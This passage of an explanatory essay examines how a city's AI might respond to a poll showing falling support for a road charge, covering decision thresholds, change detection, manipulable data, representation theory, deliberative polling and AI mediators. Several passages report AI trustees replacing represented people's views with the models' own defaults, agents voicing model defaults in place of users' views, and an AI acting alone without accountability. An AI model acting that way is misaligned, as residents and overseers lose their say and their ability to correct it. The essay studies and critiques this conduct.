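*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

If a wrong cut does three times as much harm as a right one does good, the AI should make the cut only if the probability that it is right is above 75 per cent. The poll alone leaves the probability far below that threshold, and a panel that confirms the drop raises it to just above. The AI also needs a threshold for the size of the shift, like the one Bastian and colleagues use for a relevant change, because it could be certain of a shift too small to matter.

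Doctors use the same rule to decide whether to treat a patient without a firm diagnosis. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* traces it to a 1975 paper by Pauker and Kassirer. In *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, De Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023) reviewed attempts to find the threshold for treating tuberculosis. Calculations from the harms of the disease and the treatment put it at about 2 to 3 per cent, but most doctors said they would not treat below 20 to 50 per cent, possibly because they gave more weight to a death they caused by treating than to one they allowed by not treating. City officials might likewise blame themselves more for wrongly cutting a charge than for leaving an unpopular one in place. Whether that should raise *C* is a value judgement.

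The threshold also depends on the patient. In a South African study of imaginary cases of people with HIV, doctors' decisions implied a threshold of about 80 per cent for stable hospital patients with possible tuberculosis outside the brain. For unstable patients, who might die without treatment, the threshold was 3.4 per cent. By the same logic, the city should not use one threshold for every decision about the charge.

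### What it is worth to wait

Waiting for the panel has a price. If support has really fallen, residents spend those weeks paying a charge that most of them no longer want. Let this delay cost a tenth of *B*. A correct cut after the panel then brings only 0.9*B*, and the threshold rises to

3*B* / (0.9*B* + 3*B*) ≈ 0.77

The panel's 80 per cent still exceeds this, so the AI would cut the charge if the panel confirmed the drop and leave it alone otherwise. The average result of each choice is:

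- cutting now: 2/7 × *B* − 5/7 × 3*B* ≈ −1.86*B*
- waiting for the panel: 2/7 × 0.90 × 0.9*B* − 5/7 × 0.09 × 3*B* ≈ 0.04*B*
- leaving the charge alone: 0

Waiting is far better than cutting at once, but only slightly better than doing nothing. If the loss from delay were more than a quarter of *B*, doing nothing would be best. Waiting would be worth much more, 0.17*B*, if the panel wrongly showed a drop 3 per cent of the time instead of 9.

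The value of waiting also depends on how easily the city can undo a mistake. The table keeps everything else the same and varies *C*:

| Loss from a wrong cut | Threshold for cutting now instead of never | Average result of cutting now | Average result of waiting | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05*B* | 5 per cent | 0.25*B* | 0.23*B* | cut now |
| 0.25*B* | 20 per cent | 0.11*B* | 0.22*B* | wait |
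| *B* | 50 per cent | −0.43*B* | 0.17*B* | wait |
| 3*B* | 75 per cent | −1.86*B* | 0.04*B* | wait |
| 10*B* | 91 per cent | −6.86*B* | 0 | leave alone |

The first row might describe a cut that the city can reverse next week, and the last might describe scrapping the cameras and selling the land. In the second row, the probability of a real shift is 29 per cent, which exceeds the threshold of 20 per cent, but waiting yields about twice as much as acting now. Passing the threshold means only that acting now is better than never acting. In the last row, the AI would not be certain enough to act even if a panel confirmed the drop, so consulting the panel would be pointless.

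Pauker and Kassirer therefore split the threshold in two when a further test is available. Below the lower threshold, even a positive result would not justify treatment, and above the upper one, treatment would be justified even after a negative result. With *C* at 3*B* and the harm from delay included, the city's two thresholds are 25 and 93 per cent. The AI's estimate of 29 per cent is only just inside the range where the panel is worth consulting. De Rooij and colleagues note that when a test is costly or harmful, a doctor whose patient barely exceeds the lower threshold may do better to watch and wait.

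### Choices that cannot be undone

Economists call the benefit of waiting for information before an irreversible choice "option value". Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher introduced the idea into environmental economics in 1974, as did Claude Henry. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains it with a forest that a country can clear for farming now or later. Waiting brings a total benefit of 320 if the country then keeps a forest that proves valuable, 60 if it keeps one that proves nearly worthless, and 140 if it clears the forest later.

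If the forest is equally likely to prove valuable or nearly worthless, a promise to preserve it forever is worth 190, the average of 320 and 60. Waiting is worth 230, or 40 more, because the country can learn which kind of forest it has before deciding, then keep a valuable one or clear a nearly worthless one.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, shows that this idea is formally the same as the option to postpone an investment in finance. In both cases

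option value = average of the best results − best of the average results

The first term applies to someone who learns the facts before choosing, and the second to someone who must choose without them. For the city, the second term is zero, which is the value of leaving the charge alone. The option to consult the panel is therefore worth 0.04*B* after subtracting the loss from delay. Measuring the option against the loss from a rash cut would greatly overstate its value.

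Waiting has value only if the decision-maker learns something from it. An AI that delays for a month and then looks at the same kind of poll gains little. Inaction can also do permanent damage. The OECD gives the example of climate change, where waiting avoids wasted spending but allows more warming. In the city, a shop that loses its customers because of the charge may close before the panel reports. The AI should count such losses against waiting.

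### Detecting a change as quickly as possible

The calculation so far concerns one suspicious week, but the AI receives a poll every week and can always wait for another. In the 1960s the mathematician Albert Shiryaev studied when an observer in this position should raise the alarm. He looked for the rule that minimises

P(alarm before the change) + *λ* × average delay after the change

The number *λ* is the harm of one week's delay divided by the harm of a false alarm. Shiryaev proved that if the change has the same chance of happening each week until it happens, the best rule is to raise the alarm when the probability that it has happened passes a fixed level. Halme and Koivunen (2026) report in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* that a level of 75 per cent keeps the probability of a false alarm at or below 25 per cent.

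Each week the AI first adds the chance that the change came that week, then updates on the new poll. For example, support might have a 2 per cent chance each week of falling from 54 to 50 per cent, and each poll might have a standard error of 1.6 points. A poll of 51 per cent is then about 4.8 times as likely after the fall as before it. Four such polls in a row would raise the probability of a change to 9, 36, 74 and then 93 per cent, and the alarm would come in the fourth week.

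Small changes take much longer to detect. Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, give an example in which the average of a noisy series rises by a tenth of its standard deviation. The rise is invisible in a graph of the data, and Shiryaev's method, with the alarm set at 80 per cent, takes about 500 observations to find it. When false alarms are rare, the shortest achievable average delay is roughly

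log(average time between false alarms) / (*d*² / 2)

where *d* is the size of the change in standard errors. If the city accepts one false alarm every ten years, a lasting fall of 4 points takes about two weeks to detect and a fall of 1.6 points takes about twelve. Allowing only one false alarm every twenty years adds less than a week and a half to the longer delay. Fewer false alarms are therefore cheap in this model, provided that they come only from random noise.

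Phantom swings break that condition. The 93 per cent in the example is the probability that the poll's underlying level has changed, and a change in who answers would produce the same four polls. *Quickest Change Detection in the Presence of a Nuisance Change* (2019) studies this kind of problem, in which a rule must quickly detect a critical change but ignore a nuisance change, and nobody knows in advance when either will happen. A rule can do this only if the two changes affect the data differently. If a phantom swing looks exactly like a real shift and lasts as long, the odds between them stay at two to five however many polls arrive.

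### Evidence that separates the explanations

The AI therefore needs evidence whose results would differ depending on what caused the drop. Six kinds are especially useful:

| Evidence | What it helps to separate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Panel | Changed minds from a change in who answers | Members may drop out or answer in a passing mood |
| Weighting by past vote | Changed minds from a change in the political mix of the sample | Past vote may predict views on the charge poorly |
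| Behaviour, such as car trips or secret ballots | Changed wishes from a changed willingness to answer polls | Weather, prices and roadworks also change behaviour |
| Verified sample | Real residents from fake respondents | Real supporters may still refuse to answer |
| Persistence | A lasting shift from chance, a brief phantom swing or passing anger | It takes time, and some changes in who answers also last |
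| Breadth across groups | A general shift from anger or an error in one district | A phantom swing can appear in every age group and district |

A phantom swing like the one after the 2012 presidential debate can appear in every demographic group, so breadth across groups is easy to misread. It is more useful to compare groups that held different views beforehand. After Gelman and colleagues adjusted for party and past vote, the small remaining change was concentrated among independents, moderates and people who had not voted in 2008, who are the people one would expect a debate to move. The city could check whether support has fallen among residents who were lukewarm about the charge last month, or whether its keenest supporters have just dropped out of the sample.

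Persistence can be strong evidence of a real shift if the AI waits long enough. The shortage of Democrats in the 2012 data had disappeared by the third debate, 19 days after the first. If 90 per cent of real shifts but only 30 per cent of phantom swings lasted three weeks, a drop that lasted that long would raise the probability of a real shift from 29 to 55 per cent.

How long a shift lasts also affects the value of acting. The calculation has treated every real shift alike, but a cut brings little benefit if residents return to their old view before it takes effect. If half of all real shifts faded that quickly, the average gain from a correct cut would halve. The original threshold would rise from 75 to 86 per cent, and the panel's 80 per cent would no longer be enough.

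Several pieces of evidence are not always stronger than one, because the AI can multiply their likelihood ratios only if their errors are independent given the true explanation. If the same news keeps supporters from answering both the poll and the panel, the panel might show a false drop 30 per cent of the time. Its likelihood ratio would fall from ten to three, and the probability of a real shift would reach only 55 per cent. A panel in which nearly everyone responds is therefore better evidence than a larger one that many members ignore.

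### Smaller steps

The AI can often do something between cutting the charge for good and leaving it alone.

Asking again is the easiest step, if the new question can distinguish between the possible explanations. The AI learns more by asking last month's respondents for their reasons than by surveying 1,000 new people.

A small trial can test a particular remedy. If many opponents say they object to paying at night, the city could suspend the charge after 10 p.m. for a month on randomly chosen roads. Comparing these roads with the others would show how traffic and local opinion responded, but not whether the original drop in support was real.

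A partial cut lowers both the possible gain and the possible loss, but not always in the same proportion. For example, halving the cut might halve the benefit when support has really fallen but quarter the harm of a mistake, because traffic becomes a serious problem only after a large cut. With *C* at 3*B*, the threshold would then fall from 75 to 60 per cent. If gain and loss shrank in the same proportion, the threshold would stay at 75 per cent.

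An expiring cut can fill the weeks before the panel reports. If support has really fallen, it recovers the tenth of *B* that the delay would have cost. If *c* is the harm it does when support has not fallen, it is worthwhile when

2/7 × 0.1*B* > 5/7 × *c*

or when *c* is below 0.04*B*. The temporary cut has to be very cheap to be worth making on the poll alone. It also has to end by itself. If drivers quickly come to expect the lower charge and the city finds it hard to restore, the true cost of the "temporary" cut is close to that of a permanent one. Postponing an increase that was due anyway may meet this condition more easily, since residents do not have to give up a lower charge they have got used to.

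### When the inputs are wrong

The first two numbers in the calculation are the weakest. With the panel described above, waiting is worthwhile only if the odds of a real shift are at least one to three before the panel reports. The odds are that high when phantom swings occur in 5 per cent of weeks, but not when they occur in more than 6 per cent. The city could hardly tell these rates apart. In ten years of weekly polls, it would expect 26 phantom swings at the lower rate and 31 at the higher one, and such a count typically varies by about five through chance alone. For the count to be accurate, someone would also have had to identify every phantom swing correctly.

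The rates also vary from week to week. A scandal that dominates the news could make both real shifts and phantom swings more likely, so an average over quiet years would be a poor estimate of the rates during the scandal. The AI should therefore repeat the calculation with a range of plausible inputs. If waiting is best for all of them, the AI can wait without knowing the exact numbers. If the best choice depends on which inputs it uses, as it does here, the AI should prefer a step it can reverse or look for better evidence.

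Some methods of detecting a change, such as the CUSUM running total, need no prior on when the change will come. Among rules with the same average time between false alarms, CUSUM has the shortest worst-case delay. It also had the shortest worst-case delay in a simulation by Halme and Koivunen, where every method averaged 1,000 observations before a false alarm, but Shiryaev's rule was faster when the change came later. An AI using CUSUM would still have to work out what caused the change.

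People who know the rule can make any prior out of date. If campaigners learn that a seven-point drop leads to a lower charge, attacks on the poll become more likely. Adding a 3 per cent weekly chance of an attack that produces such a drop lowers the probability of a real shift after the poll from 29 to 20 per cent. If the attackers cannot reach the panel, its confirmation raises that probability to 71 per cent, just short of the threshold. If they can make the panel confirm the drop as reliably as a real shift would, the probability rises to only 36 per cent.

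An adversary may also want to hide a change. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2026) proves that an adversary who knows the detector's limit on false alarms can make a change so slight that the detection delay grows in proportion to the time between false alarms, rather than to its logarithm. Requiring fewer false alarms then adds much more delay. Such a slight change also does less damage each week, so a city might tolerate it for longer than a larger one.

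Secrecy offers some protection, but residents have good reason to want to know how the AI decides. The AI can also respond less strongly to data that people can manipulate. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) models a decision-maker who sets each person's outcome using data that the person can distort at a cost. In the paper's example, a decision-maker who ignores manipulation moves the outcome by 1 unit for every unit in the data. People then distort their data, which makes it less informative. If the decision-maker keeps adjusting to the distorted data, the response settles at 0.7 units per unit in the data.

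A response of about 0.6 does better, because moving slightly below 0.7 barely reduces accuracy at first but immediately weakens the incentive to cheat. The model concerns separate decisions about individuals, whereas everyone in the city pays the same charge, but in both cases a stronger response gives people more reason to manipulate the data. The city could limit how far one month's evidence can move the charge, which would make an attack on the poll less rewarding.

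Such a limit works only if the AI keeps to it. Once the weaker response has reduced manipulation, the data become more reliable, and in the illustration they would then justify a response of 0.75. An AI that reconsidered its rule every month would raise its response and bring the manipulation back. Someone with authority over the charge would therefore have to fix the limit in advance and deny the AI the power to change it.

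## By what authority an AI may follow public opinion

Suppose the panel and the verified sample both indicate that support for the road charge has really fallen to 47 per cent, and the fall has lasted for weeks. The AI has a good estimate of what residents prefer, but they have not instructed it to change the charge. Those who answered the pollster were giving their opinion, and most probably did not know that an AI might act on it. If the city had told them, some might have thought harder about the question and others might have exaggerated.

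### Delegates and trustees

Political theorists have long argued about whether elected representatives should act as delegates, who do what voters want, or as trustees, who do what they judge best for the voters. Edmund Burke made the case for trustees in 1774, just after Bristol's voters elected him to Parliament. "Your representative owes you, not his industry only, but his judgment," he told them. Voters who disliked his judgment could vote him out. By 1780 many of them objected to his support for Irish trade and Catholics' rights, and he withdrew from that year's election in Bristol because he expected to lose.

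Hanna Pitkin, in *The Concept of Representation* (1967), argues that neither view is adequate alone. A representative should act in her constituents' interests and use her own judgement, but she should not often be at odds with their wishes, and she owes them an explanation when she is. Pitkin also discusses two formal conditions that theorists have placed on representation, authorisation (people gave the representative the right to act for them) and accountability (she must answer to them afterwards).

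An AI has no career or party to protect, which seems to suit it to the role of delegate. But a delegate needs instructions, and the AI has to construct them from a poll. A different question, aggregation rule or averaging period could reverse those instructions. An AI that claims only to follow the public therefore still relies on someone's judgement about these choices, and residents will find that judgement harder to notice than a politician's speech.

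*One Person, One Bot*, a short paper from 2025, proposes giving every citizen an AI delegate, trained to reflect her views, that votes on each proposed law. This system would include every citizen instead of a sample, but each vote would still be a prediction of what a citizen wants, and she might never learn how her delegate had voted.

Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, tested both roles on language models. They had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and two smaller models vote on policies for 100 invented Americans. As delegates, the models predicted how each person would vote. As trustees, they estimated how well off each person would be after a yes or a no, on a scale from 0 to 100, in each of six five-year periods. One version of the trustee then added up the estimates for each option:

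*U* = *u*₀ + *α* × *u*₁ + *α*² × *u*₂ + … + *α*⁵ × *u*₅

Here *u*₀ is the person's welfare in the first five years and *u*₅ her welfare in the last five. When *α* is close to 1, the distant future counts almost as much as the present. The trustee votes for the option with the higher total.

Trustees that gave weight to the long term moved towards expert opinion on subjects where experts largely agree. Support for limits on carbon emissions rose from 75 per cent among delegates to nearly 100 per cent among trustees. On contested subjects, the trustees moved towards the models' default positions, meaning the answers the models gave when they weren't representing anyone. GPT-4o voted in line with its default for 63 per cent of people as a delegate and 83 per cent as a trustee. Support for more immigration rose from 59 to 92 per cent.

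The first result is weaker evidence of good judgement than it looks. The models' default positions agreed with the experts on the expert subjects, so the trustees may have been following their defaults in both cases. The voters were also invented, and newer models might behave differently. Even so, residents can reasonably disagree about whether a road charge clears the streets enough to justify what drivers pay, and an AI trustee might replace their view with its own while claiming to serve their long-term interests.

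Burke's voters could vote him out, but residents cannot do the same to an AI. They can vote out the mayor who uses it, provided that she is visibly responsible for what it does. Someone must also authorise the AI's use. Bachmann and colleagues list choices that the public should influence, and the first is whether to use an AI at all. They also argue that a democratic process, such as a deliberative council with expert advice, should decide how much weight each group of stakeholders receives.

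### Devices that slow majorities

Even a properly authorised AI need not act on every majority opinion. Democracies often delay or refuse what a real majority wants, and a city could build the same checks into its AI.

A supermajority rule requires more than a simple majority of the votes. In Florida, a change to the state constitution needs 60 per cent, so a 2024 amendment to protect abortion rights failed with about 57 per cent.

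Some places require voters to approve a change twice. In Nevada, a citizen-initiated constitutional amendment must pass at two general elections in a row. In 2022 about 53 per cent of voters approved a plan for open primaries and ranked-choice voting. Two years later about 53 per cent rejected the same plan. Some voters may have changed their minds, but the second election was also a presidential one, which brings out different people.

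Entrenched rights prevent any majority from making certain decisions. Germany's constitution forbids amendments that would affect its guarantee of human dignity. On a smaller scale, the city could forbid its AI from removing disabled drivers' exemption from the charge, however unpopular the exemption became.

A measure with an expiry date ends unless someone renews it. Most Stockholm residents opposed a congestion charge before the city tried one from January to July 2006. The charge then stopped, and in September a narrow majority of the city's voters chose to bring it back. An AI that followed the polls from before the trial would have prevented residents from finding out that they could live with the charge.

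The usual objection to such devices is that most of them favour the status quo. If abolishing the road charge takes 60 per cent, 41 per cent of residents can keep it in place, even though the charge may have had no better claim to support in the first place. Florida's voters adopted their 60 per cent rule in 2006 with just under 58 per cent of the vote, less than the rule itself requires. With an AI, a supermajority rule could protect whatever setting its developers chose first.

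Defenders reply that change also does harm. People choose cars, homes and jobs with the present charge in mind, and a majority of 51 per cent in March may be gone by April. That is a good reason not to reverse a policy every month, but it is little help to someone whom the present policy harms every day. The devices also differ in how much they protect the status quo. A supermajority rule can block a majority for ever, while a second vote only delays it. An expiry date weakens the status quo, because supporters of the existing policy have to win again. The city could require two polls three months apart before any cut, and let each cut lapse after a year unless the council renews it.

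### What people would want if they knew more

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argued that a superintelligent AI should start from what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster" and had grown closer to the people we wish we were. Under his proposal, the AI should follow neither people's stated wishes nor its own idea of their welfare.

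His simplest example is a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there. It is in box B. Someone who knows this and hands him box A has done what he said but has not helped him. Fred's volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is for box B. Extrapolation means working out what a person would choose with better knowledge, more thought and the character she would like to have. Three quantities describe how far anyone should trust the result:

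- Spread is how unpredictable the extrapolated wish is. If a resident might come to support or oppose the charge depending on chance events, the spread is large.
- Muddle is self-contradiction. A resident who would complain about traffic without the charge and about the cost with it has a muddled wish.
- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as she is now. If she opposes the charge only because she hasn't heard that the new bus lanes opened on Monday, the distance is short.

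Coherence is strong agreement among many people's extrapolated wishes, with little spread or muddle and no strong opposition. It differs from a majority vote. Yudkowsky suggests that a weak, muddled preference of 60 per cent of humanity might lose to a strong, clear preference of 10 per cent.

He would also require a great deal of agreement before the AI steered humanity towards one specific future, but less before it ruled out one specific disaster. Spread, muddle and distance should weaken the case for action more quickly than the case for prevention. If people's wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI should leave the problem open, call a programmer or shut down safely rather than guess.

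By this reasoning, the city's AI could postpone a planned increase on weaker evidence than it would need to impose one. But the proposal concerns a superintelligence that can model human minds in detail, and the city has no such machine. Yudkowsky recommends much more restraint when people deal with one another. In his view, if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, others should accept Fred's answer, and nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests. Because the city's AI has only a weekly poll to go on, its position is closer to the politician's than to the superintelligence's.

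Before publishing his essay, Yudkowsky added a passage calling it "already obsolete" after two days. He now thought that the rules about coherence and influence might not belong in the AI's initial design. If large changes needed broad agreement, humanity could find it too hard to move away from whatever the programmers had chosen, which is the status quo objection again.

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account that Yudkowsky edited, describes the idea as far too difficult for anyone's first advanced AI. It also considers that most people might endorse something terrible even after ideal reflection, such as a world where they could own artificial beings and hurt them. The suggested safeguard is to give a small group, the project's contributors, a veto over the result as a whole, based on their extrapolated wishes.

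In 2023 Yudkowsky added a criticism by Thomas Cederborg. One way to combine people's extrapolated wishes is to let them bargain, on the understanding that if they fail to agree, one person chosen at random decides everything. Suppose 99 per cent of people would create a world worth 1 to everyone else, and 1 per cent would create one worth −100. The random choice is then worth

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

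This starting point for the bargain is worse than nothing, so the majority would give up almost everything to avoid it, and the most malicious 1 per cent would control the bargain. Yudkowsky agreed that this rules it out. He added that anyone who could miss the problem, possibly including himself, was not reliably clever enough to build the system.

Others doubt that extrapolation leads to coherence. A commenter in *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation* argued that people's ideals differ more than their everyday wishes, so extrapolating further will reduce agreement. A reader on Arbital questioned giving every living person equal weight. One could also count everyone who has ever lived or will live, or weight people by their present influence, and the reader saw no obvious reason why everyone would settle on the same choice.

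### Fair terms for people who disagree

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel expects people to keep disagreeing about morality. He therefore argues that developers should look for fair principles that people with different beliefs could endorse, rather than for the true moral principles. He considers three ways to find fair principles. Developers could build on values that many cultures already share, such as human rights. They could ask which principles people would choose if they did not know their own position in society. Or they could use democratic methods to combine people's views.

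Residents who will never agree about the road charge might still agree on a procedure for changing it. They are more likely to do so before opinion shifts, when neither side knows whom the procedure will favour next.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) goes further and rejects preferences as the target of alignment. It argues that an AI should meet standards suited to its social role, and that the people it affects should negotiate and agree on those standards. For the city's AI, the standards might resemble those of a civil servant, who must report figures accurately, treat districts equally, give reasons and stay within the law. The AI would then have a duty to report a fall in support, and possibly to act on it, depending on what its role allows. The standards would prevent it from dropping the charge just because a majority had changed sides,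 but someone would still have to revise them when they became outdated.

Seth Baum's *Social choice ethics in artificial intelligence* (2020) explains that society has no single ethical view for an AI to find, so designers must first decide whose views count (standing), how to identify those views (measurement), and how to combine them (aggregation). Designers cannot leave these decisions to the AI, because it would need the answers before it could consult anyone.

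Standing, or whose views count, can by itself reverse the result of the road-charge poll. If the city has 500,000 adults and 54 per cent support the charge, it has a majority. If the city also counts 100,000 commuters from neighbouring towns, of whom 20 per cent support it, support falls to 48 per cent. Baum notes that approaches without voting face similar questions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, for example, need to know who should take part in negotiating an AI's role.

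### Asking people to think again

No one can calculate what residents would want after ideal reflection, but the city can ask some of them to reflect. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll for this purpose. Organisers question a random sample, give its members balanced information, and bring them together to talk in small groups and question experts. They then ask the original questions again. The second set of answers provides an estimate of considered opinion, the view a person holds after learning about an issue and discussing it.

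Opinions can change a lot in deliberative polls. Between 1996 and 1998, electricity companies in Texas held eight deliberative polls of their customers, and the average share willing to pay more for renewable energy rose from 52 to 84 per cent. In 2019, Fishkin and his colleagues brought more than 500 American voters together for a long weekend. The share of Republican participants who wanted to require undocumented immigrants to leave before applying to live in the country legally fell from 79 to 40 per cent.

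To test the shift in opinion on the road charge, the city could recruit 1,000 residents and choose half of them by lot to deliberate for a weekend. The others would only answer the questions again. If support rose to 54 per cent among those who deliberated and stayed at 47 per cent among the others, the difference would be about 2.2 standard errors, and the fall in support would seem to depend partly on missing information or a lack of discussion. If support stayed near 47 per cent in both groups, the shift would have persisted after deliberation, at least among the people who attended.

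Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, stress that a deliberative poll describes a hypothetical public. The other residents have not spent a weekend on the subject, so 54 per cent support among participants does not mean that the city supports the charge. The organisers also choose the questions and the possible answers. Recruitment is another weakness. In citizens' assemblies, a related method in which a cross-section of the public writes recommendations, typically only 8 to 13 per cent of the people invited agree to take part. If angry opponents are less willing than supporters to give up a weekend, differential nonresponse will distort a deliberative poll as it distorts an ordinary one.

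More fundamentally, they argue that no method simply records a preference that already existed. A secret ballot protects people from pressure and a public vote makes them answerable to others, so the same group may decide differently under each, and neither result is clearly the group's real will. *Constructive Alignment* cites research in which people's preferences changed depending on whether they were asked to choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. Some methods are still better than others, since a question that hides the price of the charge is worse than one that states it. But the city would be wrong to treat considered opinion as the true preference and ordinary opinion as a mistake.

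### The Habermas Machine

Deliberation in person is slow and expensive, so researchers at Google DeepMind built an AI mediator, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It works through written opinions in several steps:

1. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question.
2. A language model drafts four statements that might express the group's common ground. A reward model predicts how much each member would endorse them.
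3. The members rank the statements and write criticisms of the winner.
4. The language model drafts four new statements that take the criticisms into account.
5. The members rate the new statements and choose between the first winner and the revised one.

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested an AI mediator with 5,734 participants. People preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators in 56 per cent of cases, according to *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics* (Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health). They found the AI's statements clearer and better at presenting the majority's position, but not significantly better or worse at including the minority's. Disagreement fell in groups that used the AI, but not in groups that talked without a mediator.

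The experiments included a virtual citizens' assembly with a demographically representative British sample. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026), which reuses the assembly's data, reports that groups of four or five spent about 15 minutes on each question. That is enough time to read and react to other people's reasons, but much less than the weekend a deliberative poll takes.

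*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), a review that examines the system, reports that the first statements reflected majority and minority views in proportion to the size of each group. The statements revised after the criticisms gave minority views more than their proportional weight. That may help a group reach a statement that everyone can accept, but it makes the statement a poor measure of how many people hold each view.

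Critics dispute the aim as well as the method. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's objection that Habermas himself did not think deliberation should aim at consensus. Palomo Hernández argues that the training data, the target and the aggregation rule each contain a view of what deliberation is for. Revel and Pénigaud object that members of the group never talk to one another, and that adding up statements does not replace having to justify oneself to another person. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, likewise argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships in democratic debate.

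The fall in disagreement is also ambiguous for an AI that follows opinion. People may have converged because they understood one another better, or because a fluent statement influenced them. If the city's AI wrote the statement and then counted the agreement as public support, it would again be following opinions it had helped to create.

Using an AI may also change who takes part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports on a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation with AI than one without it, especially if they were sceptical of AI. If those sceptics also dislike an AI-run road charge, an AI-mediated assembly would overstate support for it.

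### Agents that deliberate for people

A platform called Habermolt removes most of the human effort. Each user's AI agent interviews her, keeps notes on her views, and can join deliberations while she is away. The agents write and rank statements, and the platform keeps recalculating which one has the most support. Users can edit or withdraw anything their agent has written in their name. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) reports on the platform after 140 deliberations with 159 agents and 2,404 opinions.

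Researchers compared opinions that agents wrote from their notes with opinions written after an interview on the specific topic. Opinions in the same deliberation had an average similarity in meaning of 0.745 without the interview and 0.649 with it, where higher scores mean more alike. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions written without an interview began with the same phrase. Longer notes did not make opinions more distinctive. The comparison is rough because only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and the people interviewed may already have had more unusual views. It still suggests that the agents were partly giving the language models' usual answers instead of their users' views.

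Low and colleagues also compared ten methods for producing a single statement from the opinions in ten deliberations, using two language models as judges. No method was best at both representing the participants and giving a policymaker something to act on. A statement that represented everyone in the city might be too vague to help the council decide what to do about the charge.

### Report, act within limits or act alone

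A city deciding how much power to give its AI has three broad options, which differ mainly in who makes the final decision and who is accountable for it.

| | Report to accountable people | Act within limits they set | Act alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides on a cut | The council | The AI, up to a fixed amount | The AI |
| Speed | Weeks or months | Days | Days |
| Harm if the AI misreads opinion | Depends on whether the council notices | Small, if the limits are tight | Potentially large |
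| Who answers for a mistake | The council | The council, which set the limits | Nobody whom residents can remove |

Under the first mandate, the AI tells the council how far support has fallen, which explanations remain possible and how likely each is. The council may know things the poll cannot show, such as a legal duty to reduce pollution, and voters can punish it for its decision. But officials may simply approve whatever the AI recommends. To make that harder, the AI could present the evidence for several options without recommending one, and an independent statistician could check the figures.

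Under the second, the council might let the AI move the charge by up to 50 pence a month, between £6 and £10, after a panel has confirmed a shift. The council would also set in advance the thresholds for acting. Limits can also protect particular groups. Wojtowicz and colleagues show how to choose the policy with the greatest total welfare while capping the harm to any person or group, provided that people's preferences fit their model. The city could use such a cap to protect nurses who drive at night from a policy that slightly benefits everyone else. The council has to set the cap itself, because the method can't be used to find the best policy without one.

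Letting an AI act alone has some advantages, since it could respond before a shop closed and lobbyists could not win it over with hospitality. Revel and Pénigaud discuss this possibility using *Franchise*, a 1955 story by Isaac Asimov in which a computer interviews one voter and then decides who will run the country. They give three reasons against letting such systems make binding decisions. People cannot give informed consent to rules they do not understand. A language model cannot take moral responsibility for a decision, so nobody can hold it to account. And people who regard an AI as wiser than themselves may stop questioning it.

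Their first reason applies most strongly to language models that summarise thousands of comments. A published rule that lowers the charge by 50 pence after two bad polls is easy to understand, possibly easier than the council's own reasoning. The other two reasons also apply to that rule if nobody in office must defend it or can suspend it. Revel and Pénigaud would use AI summaries of public opinion as a compass and leave binding decisions to institutions that people can challenge.

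Developers' published rules also distinguish opinion from authority. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks the company's own rules above instructions from businesses that use its models, and ranks business instructions above those from users. By default, text that a model finds in a document or through a tool has no authority over it. A poll that the city's AI looked up would therefore be information rather than an instruction, however large the majority.

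Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models asks them to consider whether people gained power by a fair process, remain subject to checks, and act openly. A model that disagrees with an instruction should object or decline rather than act on its own. Anthropic's official processes make the final decision on questions of safety. The constitution bases this on current law and custom, which make Anthropic responsible for the models, and not on any special wisdom of the company.

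Private companies wrote the rules in both documents, and neither document was written for a city that sets a road charge. The public can influence the rules through exercises such as OpenAI's 2025 survey, but the company decides which suggestions to accept. A council that bought such a model would therefore need to check that the developer's rules allowed the council to apply its own, and to keep the power to switch the system off without asking the developer.
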